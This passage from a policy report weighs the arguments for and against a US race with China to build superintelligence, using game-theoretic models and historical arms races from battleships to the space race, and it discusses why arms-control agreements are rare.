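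Aschenbrenner prefers democracy because it lets people notice and correct their mistakes, rather than because democracies have better values. He says he does not know what the right values are. He doesn't know what China's leaders intend either, and accepts that they might leave other countries alone. But he thinks their record, including the mass internment of Uyghurs, makes it reckless to count on that.

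He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". A government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see how much it could gain from a lead of a few months. Each side would be tempted to start a secret crash programme and would suspect the other of having one. He would rather the United States and its allies built a lead of about two years, spent part of it on safety, and offered China a deal once it was clear who would win. The Americans would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

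In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei adds that a balance of power would not be enough. Even if no great power could conquer the others, each could use AI to repress its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He wants a coalition of democracies strong enough to defend itself and to limit what dictatorships can do with AI.

Put together, the argument has five premises:

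1. If the democracies hold back, an authoritarian state will build superintelligence anyway.
2. Whoever builds it first gains lasting power.
3. An authoritarian winner would be far worse than a democratic one.
4. Trying to win makes a democratic lead more likely.
5. The extra risk of catastrophe is worth it.

### What counts as winning

American officials talk more about American dominance than about democracy. Sacks, for example, defines victory as a world that runs on American technology. Amodei rejects such definitions. He says that selling chips to China in the name of spreading American technology is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Rendall and colleagues complain that the administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. This matters for Aschenbrenner's plan, which assumes that a victorious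 America would want a safety regime.

Amodei's position has moved since 2024, but not far. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", as Katzke and Futerman quote him. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving the United States without a serious rival.

By January 2026 Amodei was also warning about the democracies themselves. He ranked them second among those who might use AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party but ahead of other undemocratic countries with large data centres and of AI companies like his own. He compared democracies to an immune system, which fights disease but can also attack the body. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he wanted coalition members to adopt legal safeguards against abuses by their own governments.

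His view of cooperation with China has changed too. In January he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except possibly on biological weapons. By September he was calling for a global slowdown that would include China, while still supporting chip controls. He now worries more about the speed of AI development and about abuses by democracies, but he still wants democracies to lead.

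| | Aschenbrenner | Amodei | Trump administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What winning means | A lead of about two years in superintelligence | A coalition of democracies that is well ahead in powerful AI | American dominance, with the world using American technology |
| Chips for China | Keep the export controls | Sell none, and get allies to do the same | Restrict the best and license some others |
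| Agreement with China | Once it is clear that America will win | On biological weapons and, since September 2026, on pace | A dialogue, but no limits on development |
| What to fix at home | Poor security at the laboratories | Weak checks on governments and companies | Regulation that slows companies down |

Anthropic supports strict chip controls and protection against distillation to help democracies keep their lead, though both would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

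### Will someone build it anyway?

In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to mobilise once rising AI revenue and the automation of programming made AGI look close. By January 2026 AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but China's published plans still focus on AI adoption. He may have been wrong only about the timing. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to his essays, makes the more serious charge that his story about national security helps create the dangerous world it describes.

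If superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably be able to build it eventually, because chips and methods keep improving. But the case for racing also depends on a hostile state getting there soon even if the democracies slow down. Chinese developers who rely on copying American models would probably slow down as well, at least for a while.

What the democracies do also affects how likely a rival is to go ahead. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, Washington thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control and threatening human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad whether or not China can control it. A government that cares only about national survival will then go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%. But if an agreement, or just a less frightened Chinese leadership,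 brought the 20% below 10%, the same government would hold back for the same selfish reason.

This is why they call the race a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because they think a country would gain little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the country would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back.

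### How much worse would the wrong winner be?

The second and third premises depend on each other. If nuclear weapons would still protect a country that fell behind, as Fearon expects, an authoritarian lead would be bad, but other countries could recover from it. Amodei is unwilling to rely on nuclear deterrence. He suggests that a country might take over others using only surveillance and propaganda, and that its victims might never have a clear moment to threaten retaliation.

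In June, Amodei wrote that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. That is probably an exaggeration, since about five centuries separate the two armies. At the tenfold acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely, three years would bring about thirty years of progress at the normal pace. That would still be a large lead. Aschenbrenner thinks the coalition that crushed Iraq in 1991 was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology.

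Katzke and Futerman point out that a decisive advantage also has to arrive suddenly. If AI improved armies only gradually, other states would notice and could keep up or interfere. The second premise is therefore plausible if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, and doubtful otherwise.

The third premise is the strongest of the five, but people can accept it and still disagree about how much risk it justifies. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who fear that officials who share this view might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner never says how a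 Chinese victory would compare with extinction, although his conclusion depends on that comparison.

A writer in Current Affairs, an American magazine, rejects the division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies as shockingly simplistic. The writer also objects that Amodei is giving dangerous systems to an American military that has itself attacked other countries.

Aschenbrenner gives the best reply. Democracies can behave very badly abroad, but voters can remove their governments, courts can overrule them, and journalists can expose them. A permanent dictatorship would have no such means of correction. The reply fails if elections, courts and a free press do not survive the victory.

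### What victory could do to the winner

An AI that gave the United States a decisive advantage over foreign armies would give whoever controlled it the same advantage over other Americans. Katzke and Futerman consider this the third great danger of a race, after war and loss of control over AI. A company, the head of a government project or part of the security establishment might control the AI, and the country's freedom would then depend on their goodwill and competence. Racing makes this danger worse because a government in a race develops its AI quickly, in secret and without asking the public.

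They compare the problem to soldiers receiving an illegal order. People want soldiers to refuse such orders and would want a superintelligence to do the same. But somebody would have to decide which principles override its operators' instructions, which is as much a constitutional question as a technical one.

Amodei worries that a drone army could have too few "fingers on the button". He also gives an example of how a government could use AI to get around existing law. The American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Until now the recordings would have been of little use, because nobody could listen to them all. AI could transcribe and connect them, and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

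A writer in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that the winner of the race could reshape the world order. The writer also argues that a slide into authoritarianism becomes more likely when national security concerns coincide with easy ways of gathering information about citizens, as they would in an AI race.

In June, Amodei proposed several safeguards:

- Courts, legislators and senior officials should be able to restrain autonomous weapons, perhaps with an off switch in the hands of judges or a legal panel.
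- Governments should not use fully autonomous weapons against their own people, including in law enforcement.
- American agencies should no longer be able to buy bulk data about Americans from private companies.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

Amodei also wants stronger checks on AI companies. These are sensible ideas, but they take time. He himself complains that Congress may need several years to act, while AI could become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in one or two. A race at full speed could produce AI that powerful before anyone passes the laws to restrain it.

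Katzke and Futerman go further and conclude that a successful American project would probably undermine liberal democracy. They show that this could happen, but not that it is likely. The risk depends largely on how the country organises its AI. One faction would find it harder to seize several laboratories that judges and legislators can inspect than a single secret project. This is a reason to prefer Amodei's version of victory to a new Manhattan Project, even though a Manhattan Project might be faster.

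### Can racing defeat itself?

Chip controls and better protection of model weights can help the democracies stay ahead without making them hurry. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue against a different way of trying to win, a crash programme for superintelligence. They explicitly say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

Their method is to accept what the advocates of racing assume. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. But a well-informed rival would then see an American project as a threat to its existence, and it might attack before the project succeeded. They see only three ways to avoid a significant risk of this:

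1. The rival does not understand what superintelligence would mean. But in that case it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
2. The United States hides how close it is. This would be very difficult, because foreign intelligence agencies can watch construction, electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
3. The rival thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and neither side has time to spare for safety.

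The third case exposes a problem at the centre of Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants a lead long enough to allow time for safety work, but a long lead would also give China the most reason to attack. Espionage creates a similar problem, because the lead disappears if China can steal American research, while sabotage or an attack looks more attractive if it can't. Aschenbrenner sees part of this danger, and wants to offer China a deal partly to prevent a last-ditch attack. But he would make the offer only when the United States was clearly going to win, and by then China might already have acted.

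The same assumptions also make loss of control more dangerous. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of great powers would be disastrous if nobody could control it. If its abilities improved suddenly, researchers would have hardly any time to check whether their safety methods still worked.

The physicist Max Tegmark also argues, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, that the strategy is against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. "Entente" is Amodei's word for the coalition of democracies.

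*The Manhattan Trap* is persuasive against the view that a few months' lead will decide everything. It is less persuasive against more modest arguments for winning, because a government that expects AI to bring gradual advantages has less reason to fear a sudden attack and more time to work on control. Even on the paper's own assumptions, racing is not always self-defeating. If Burdette and Demelash are right that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely, racing could succeed, but a government would still have to weigh the risk against the benefits.

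Rendall and colleagues also question what would happen after victory. The United States would have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. They find it unclear how Aschenbrenner expects this to work. His promise of non-interference avoids the second option, but it would leave the Chinese people under the kind of government he fears most.

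### When is the added risk worth it?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. A democratic lead is worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and an authoritarian lead *a*. Without racing, there is a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if the world avoids one, the democracies have a 60% chance of leading. Racing raises that chance to 80%, but it also raises the risk of catastrophe to *r*.

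Take *a* = 0.5, so that an authoritarian lead is half as good as a democratic one. Without racing, the expected value is

0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.72.

With racing, it is

(1 − *r*) × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9 × (1 − *r*).

The two are equal when *r* is 20%, so racing is worthwhile only if it keeps the risk below 20%. The second column of the table gives this limit for three values of *a*.

| Value of an authoritarian lead (*a*) | Racing pays if the risk of catastrophe is below | Risk in the 2013 racing model |
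|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 18.8% |
| 0.9 (nearly as good as a democratic lead) | 11.8% | 10.1% |

Someone who thinks an authoritarian victory would be as bad as extinction can therefore accept more than three times the original risk, while someone like Compton can accept only a little more than 10%. Someone who considers permanent tyranny worse than extinction can accept even more, up to about 49% at *a* = −0.5.

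But *a* also affects how dangerous the race is. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, *a* equals 1 minus enmity, so teams take fewer precautions when *a* is lower. The last column shows the resulting risk for two teams that each know only their own capability, where skill varies over twice the range of safety (µ = 2). Believing that *a* is low justifies accepting more risk, but it also leads teams to take more. In this example, when *a* is 0, they take slightly more risk than that belief justifies.

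The exact comparison means little because the answer changes with µ. The model's risk is above the limit in every row at µ = 1, where cutting corners helps more, and below it in every row at µ = 3. But a government that treats its own enmity as a reason to race cannot assume that this enmity leaves the risk of racing unchanged. Its rival's enmity matters too, and American talk of dominance is likely to increase it.

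The value of racing also depends on the alternatives. If chip controls and better security gave the democracies a 70% chance of leading without a race, the limit at *a* = 0 would fall from 32.5% to about 21%. So people who think those measures work well should be less willing to take risks by racing.

The case for winning is strongest if an authoritarian victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, racing would greatly improve the democracies' chances, and developers would remain careful under pressure. The first two claims are at least arguable. The third is hard to reconcile with them, because developers have the most reason to cut corners in a race with so much at stake.

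### Who are "the democracies"?

This report has so far treated the democracies as one player, but only one of them, the United States, is close to winning. The others might prefer an American victory to a Chinese one but still dislike depending on Washington.

Under Amodei's proposal, coalition members would freely share chips and the machines that make them, and work together to deny both to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, help defend each other, share intelligence and speed up each other's approval of new medicines. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, but the proposal does not mention joint control of the most powerful models or give allies a vote on how fast to develop them. Most allies would therefore have no authority over the technology that mattered most. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the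 plan as an alliance of like-minded democracies that wall themselves off from autocracies.

A US order may have reminded the allies how little they control. On 12 June 2026, the day after Amodei published the proposal, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Fudan is a Chinese university with no reason to flatter American policy, and it published its account only three days after the order. If the account is accurate, the order was the opposite of Amodei's coalition, because a ban on foreign users in general would treat users in Britain the same as users in China.

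Allies could respond by building more of their own AI infrastructure. The European Union announced in 2025 that it would help pay for AI "gigafactories", large data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These would give European developers more computing power, but most of the suitable chips are American designs, so Washington would still have influence. Others want to share control instead. Katzke and Futerman mention proposals for a single international project to build superintelligence, which could give smaller countries a formal role. But it would also concentrate power in one place, and the United States has little reason to agree while it is ahead.

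Another difficulty is deciding which countries can join the coalition. Amodei wants members to have safeguards similar to those he proposes for the United States. The United States, which would lead the coalition, does not yet meet that standard because it lacks some of these safeguards, including a ban on government purchases of bulk data. It also presumes approval for most sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. Amodei lists undemocratic countries with large data centres among his threats, because their rulers could seize the equipment and run powerful AI for their own purposes.

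Amodei would start with democracies and gradually admit other countries that met the standards. This could encourage reform, if the members were willing to turn away a rich customer or a useful military partner that refused to change. But the partnerships Washington is making seem to depend more on money, energy and loyalty than on elections.

America's allies have bargaining power because the best chip factories need Dutch and Japanese machines. They could support export controls in exchange for guaranteed access to American models, the right to inspect dangerous ones, and a say in when to slow down. They would be wise to ask soon, because the United States might no longer need their help once it had a decisive lead.

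## How did earlier races over dangerous technologies go?

The White House compares the AI race to the space race, and the commission that advises Congress on China wants a new Manhattan Project. The historical evidence for these comparisons is mixed. In most of the races below, at least one government badly misjudged what its rival was doing. Haste led to deaths in several of them, and few countries that took the lead gained lasting power from it. Agreements worked best when each side could check on the other without asking permission.

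### Battleships, 1898 to 1922

Germany began a rapid naval build-up in 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned it, wanted a fleet so strong that Britain would make concessions rather than risk fighting it, though he did not expect to defeat the Royal Navy. Britain responded with more ships and, in 1906, with HMS Dreadnought, a battleship as powerful as two or three older ones. But the new design also made Britain's older battleships obsolete, so Germany had less catching up to do.

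Germany really was building up its navy, but British officials exaggerated the build-up. In 1909 the Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly building ships faster than its published programme. Some of the warnings came from H. H. Mulliner, the head of an arms firm that wanted naval orders. After a public outcry, the government ordered eight dreadnoughts in one year instead of four. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the extra ships, later wrote that the Admiralty's gloomy forecasts for 1912 had not come true.

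Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, considers it misleading to call the Anglo-German naval race the prototype of the modern arms race, as people often do. Clear-headed observers in both countries saw almost at once that Germany would lose. Britain entered the First World War with 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction, and Germany with 26. The British war secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February 1912 to explore a limit on shipbuilding, but Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, because neither side would accept terms that put it at a disadvantage. Germany's debts, which had doubled between 1900 and 1908, did more to end the race, and from 1912 the government gave priority to the army.

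Competition also made the ships less safe. Three British battlecruisers blew up at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, killing more than 3,300 men. The historian Nicholas Lambert attributes the losses largely to crews who had stacked explosive charges outside the magazines and left protective doors open so they could fire faster.

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan began another naval race, and this one ended in a treaty. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American ships. The treaty of February 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It provided for no inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes British, American and French officials who thought nobody could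 hide the construction of a battleship. Spies and newspapers could check the numbers, and each ship took years to build, which left time to respond to any cheating.

The treaty's limits held until the mid-1930s, when Japan abandoned them. They saved the powers money on battleships but did not stop them from spending it on cruisers and aircraft. The treaty could not change what Japan's later leaders wanted, and it did not prevent the Second World War.

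### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project began as a race against a German bomb programme that hardly existed. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that it might lead to a bomb. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not arrive in time to affect the war, and German research stayed small. The Americans, who did not know this, spent about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at the project's peak.

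In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The project continued, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos the next month because his reason for being there was gone. In a 1985 essay he recalled that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it could save American lives in the war with Japan. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarking in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test.

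The leaders of the Manhattan Project accepted some risks to save time. At the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington state, operators dissolved fuel before much of its radioactive iodine had decayed, and the iodine drifted over nearby farms. The project's leaders did check the most frightening possibility, that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949, but it did not bring dominance. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, during the monopoly. The United States still had few bombs in those years, so this is better evidence against relying on a short lead than against the possibility of a decisive weapon.

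The United States tried to use its lead in atomic weapons to secure an agreement on controlling them. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal reported that inspections alone could not prevent countries from building bombs, because so much of the work was also needed for nuclear power. It proposed an international authority that would own or control the dangerous activities, from uranium mines to reactors. Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June, adding punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

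Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The United States, which was ahead, wanted controls in place before it gave up its weapons, and the Soviet Union wanted those weapons destroyed before it opened its territory. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945, so a better plan might have failed too. Aschenbrenner's idea of offering China a deal once America is clearly winning would face the same difficulty.

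### From the missile gap to the agreements of 1972

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, many Americans believed the Soviets were also far ahead in long-range missiles. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviets could have about 500 of these missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap".

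In September 1961 an American intelligence estimate, drawing on satellite photographs, put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. Americans had feared a Soviet lead, but the United States was ahead. It still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union passed the American total around 1970. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans his country would not have needed so large an arsenal. The mistaken fear had helped to start a real race, and some critics fear that talk of a race with China will do the same.

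The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze missile numbers in 1964, but reached a similar agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without inspections. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives more weight to Soviet missiles becoming easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and similar launch pads for both. By 1970 it kept its missiles in underground silos, and its space rockets were larger and differently designed. The two explanations are compatible, because each side could count silos by satellite only if they looked different from civilian launch sites.

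Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country two missile-defence sites with up to 100 interceptors per site. Both sides promised not to interfere with the satellites that checked compliance.

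The freeze limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, so the number of warheads kept rising. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that Nixon's negotiators pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage all at once. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the superpowers also wanted to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The two governments could therefore reach agreements without trusting each other or sharing a single goal. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, says such agreements arguably kept the nuclear race from getting worse, though he also attributes America's survival partly to luck.

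### Biological weapons

When Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, his government judged the weapons correctly but misjudged the Soviet Union. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but had no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

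The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its biological weapons programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. Ken Alibek, formerly its deputy director, later wrote that the network employed more than 30,000 people. The United States had ended its own programme, but Alibek and his colleagues believed it was continuing in secret. He changed his mind only after visiting American sites in December 1991.

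In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1994 Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. According to Alibek, a worker removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machines without replacing it. The accident was due to carelessness and doesn't show that competition had rushed anyone, but secrecy made it deadlier by keeping doctors from learning what they were treating.

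American officials publicly raised suspicions about the outbreak in 1980, but they could not inspect the site. Clear evidence came only when a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that detecting violations often achieves little because Washington is so keen to protect the arms control process that it rarely takes serious action against them. The Soviet case only partly supports this, because for years the Americans suspected violations but had no proof. It does show that a treaty can restrain the party that obeys it without restraining the other.

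### The Moon

The space race is the most encouraging precedent for people who want to win the AI race. On 20 April 1961, eight days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, Kennedy asked his vice-president whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". In May he announced the goal of landing a man on the Moon. Yet the historian Asif Siddiqi found that the Soviet government did not formally commit itself to the same goal until August 1964, so America had no committed rival for the first three years.

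President Kennedy had doubts about the race to the Moon. On 20 September 1963 he asked the UN General Assembly why the first flight there should be "a matter of national competition", and proposed a joint expedition. On 12 November he told NASA to prepare proposals for cooperation, but he was assassinated ten days later. Khrushchev had not formally accepted the offer, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. Nobody knows whether the plan would have succeeded, but Kennedy did offer to end a prestigious race while it was under way.

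Haste led to deaths in both countries' space programmes. A fire killed three American astronauts in a capsule on the ground in January 1967, and a Soviet cosmonaut died that April when his spacecraft's parachute failed. NASA flew no crew for more than 20 months after the fire while it redesigned the capsule. Despite this long safety pause, it landed astronauts on the Moon first, in July 1969, although the Soviet programme had also stopped for repairs during much of the same period.

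America won the race to the Moon and kept the prestige, but winning gave it no power over the Soviet Union. The race also had a finish line that everyone could recognise, and coming second endangered nobody. This makes it a poor model for the competition over superintelligence that advocates of racing have in mind.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have studied large sets of disputes because a few famous cases cannot show how arms races usually end. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 disputes. For each, he multiplied the rates at which the two states had been increasing their military strength, so the result was high only if both were arming quickly. By this measure, 82% of the disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 4% of the others.

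Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, measured arms races and counted disputes differently from Wallace, and most of the link Wallace had found between arms races and escalation disappeared. Miller (2025), reviewing the debate, describes two main criticisms of Wallace's work. Wallace's index could give a high score when only one side was arming, and much of his evidence came from splitting the world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of countries. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried several measures and sets of disputes and found a link every time, but a much weaker one than Wallace's. Miller found a similar link in newer data on rival states, though he warns that his measure of arms races is still provisional.

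| Study | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Miller's copy of Diehl's table appears to swap two of the numbers, so the counts here are the ones that match Diehl's published percentages.

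All four studies start from disputes, so they miss cases where an arms race frightened two states into avoiding a dispute altogether. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) therefore identified arms races separately from disputes, among states that were strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than rivals that were not in one, which is evidence against the idea that arms races deter conflict.

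This is good evidence against the belief that arming reliably keeps the peace. It is weaker evidence that arms races cause wars, because states that expect to fight have reason to arm first. Gibler and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for this, but no such model can fully measure how hostile two governments are. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, wanted new tests of whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

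In Miller's data, about four in five disputes that followed a mutual build-up did not become wars, and 90% of the wars had no such build-up before them. These figures are hard to apply to AI because the studies measure military build-ups, but private companies pay for most frontier AI, so the present race might barely show up in their data.

### Why agreements are rare

If two states will end up equally strong whether or not they both arm, they would save money by agreeing not to. Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom do so because inspectors sent to check for cheating may see too much. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

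In their model, state B promises not to arm and state A watches. During each period B could secretly try to build a new weapon. The attempt costs k and succeeds with probability p, and success is worth G to B compared with what it gets if the deal collapses. S is what the two sides save by having a deal instead of an arms race or a war, and A can offer B up to that much for complying. B loses this reward if the weapon succeeds, since A then learns of it, or if A detects the attempt first, which happens with probability d. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, A can keep B honest when

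[p + d(1 − p)]S ≥ pG − k.

If p = 0.2, k = 1, S = 10 and G = 30, the right side is 5, so A needs at least a 37.5% chance of detecting an attempt. If the weapon is worth 45 to B, A needs a 75% chance. Inspections can give A that chance, but they may also show A where B is weak. Suppose inspections good enough to give A more than a 50% chance would also reveal so much that A would rather attack than keep the deal. An agreement is then possible for the first weapon but not the second.

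Iraq is the most striking example in their article. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had already used inspection teams to spy, so he had reason to fear that full inspections would help someone overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

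Inspections can also reveal weakness. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Inspections can sometimes be designed to verify a ban without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty provided for narrower access. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Today's proposals for checking limits on AI include similar ideas.

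Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 kinds of weapon to find out which technologies make arms control harder. They compared how easily outsiders can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and businesses use it. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and if the technology is widely used, they will also see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

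| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with several kinds of check | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements checked by spies or limited inspections |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear materials: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites since about 1970 and biotechnology since 1953: almost no agreements |

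They call the last combination a "dead zone". The only agreement on a technology in this zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which nobody could verify. Satellites show how a technology can move into the zone. Early satellites had few uses, and each side could tell what the other's were for. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also disable one. The superpowers tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Reagan administration reported in 1984 that inspections could pose an "unacceptable risk" to American secrets.

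Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone too. This is convincing for most military uses, because the software in a targeting system may look much like the software in a delivery drone. But they did not test their theory on AI, because their 24 cases excluded technologies that mainly improve other weapons. Whether the prediction holds also depends on what an agreement would limit. A limit on training frontier models could focus on large data centres, which are easier to find than code. Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting harmful behaviour instead of capabilities, which would avoid many of the inspections but catch a violation only after the damage is done. That might be acceptable for hacking, but not for an AI that has escaped human control.

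### The cases side by side

| Race | Was the rival racing? | Did haste reduce safety? | Did anyone win lastingly? | What limited it? | Could the sides check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1898–1922 | Yes, but Britain exaggerated German plans in 1909 | Yes, in pursuit of faster firing | Britain won the race but still had to fight a war | German debts, then the 1922 treaty | Yes, with spies and newspapers |
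| Atomic bomb, 1942–1949 | Germany hardly, the Soviet Union from 1945 | Yes, as at Hanford | No, the monopoly lasted four years | Nothing, since the Baruch Plan failed | Only with deep access to Soviet territory |
| Missiles, 1957–1972 | Yes, but far behind at first | Not clear from these events | No | The 1972 agreements | Yes, by satellite |
| Biological weapons, 1969–1992 | The Soviet Union yes, the United States no | Carelessness and secrecy killed people | No | A treaty that one side broke | No |
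| Moon landing, 1961–1969 | Not formally until 1964 | Probably, on both sides | Yes, but only in prestige | Cost and loss of interest after the landing | Largely, since launches were visible |
| AI, in 2026 | Yes in business, probably not to superintelligence | It weakened promises, with less clear effects on safety work | Not so far, with a lead of about seven months | Chip controls and voluntary promises | Data centres partly, software hardly |

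Governments both overestimated and underestimated their rivals. They believed in races that were not happening, but the Americans also failed to see how large one real Soviet programme was. A government that uses this history to dismiss every warning about China would also be making a mistake.

### How AI differs

**Private developers.** Arms firms lobbied for battleships, as Mulliner did, but a government could end the race by cancelling its orders. DuPont built and ran the Hanford plant for a fee of one dollar, and the government was its only customer for plutonium. AI companies have other customers, which makes a government's promise of restraint harder to keep. But when companies release their models publicly, outsiders can judge a rival's progress more easily. Anyone can download most leading Chinese models, whereas American officials in 1958 could not buy a Soviet missile and test it.

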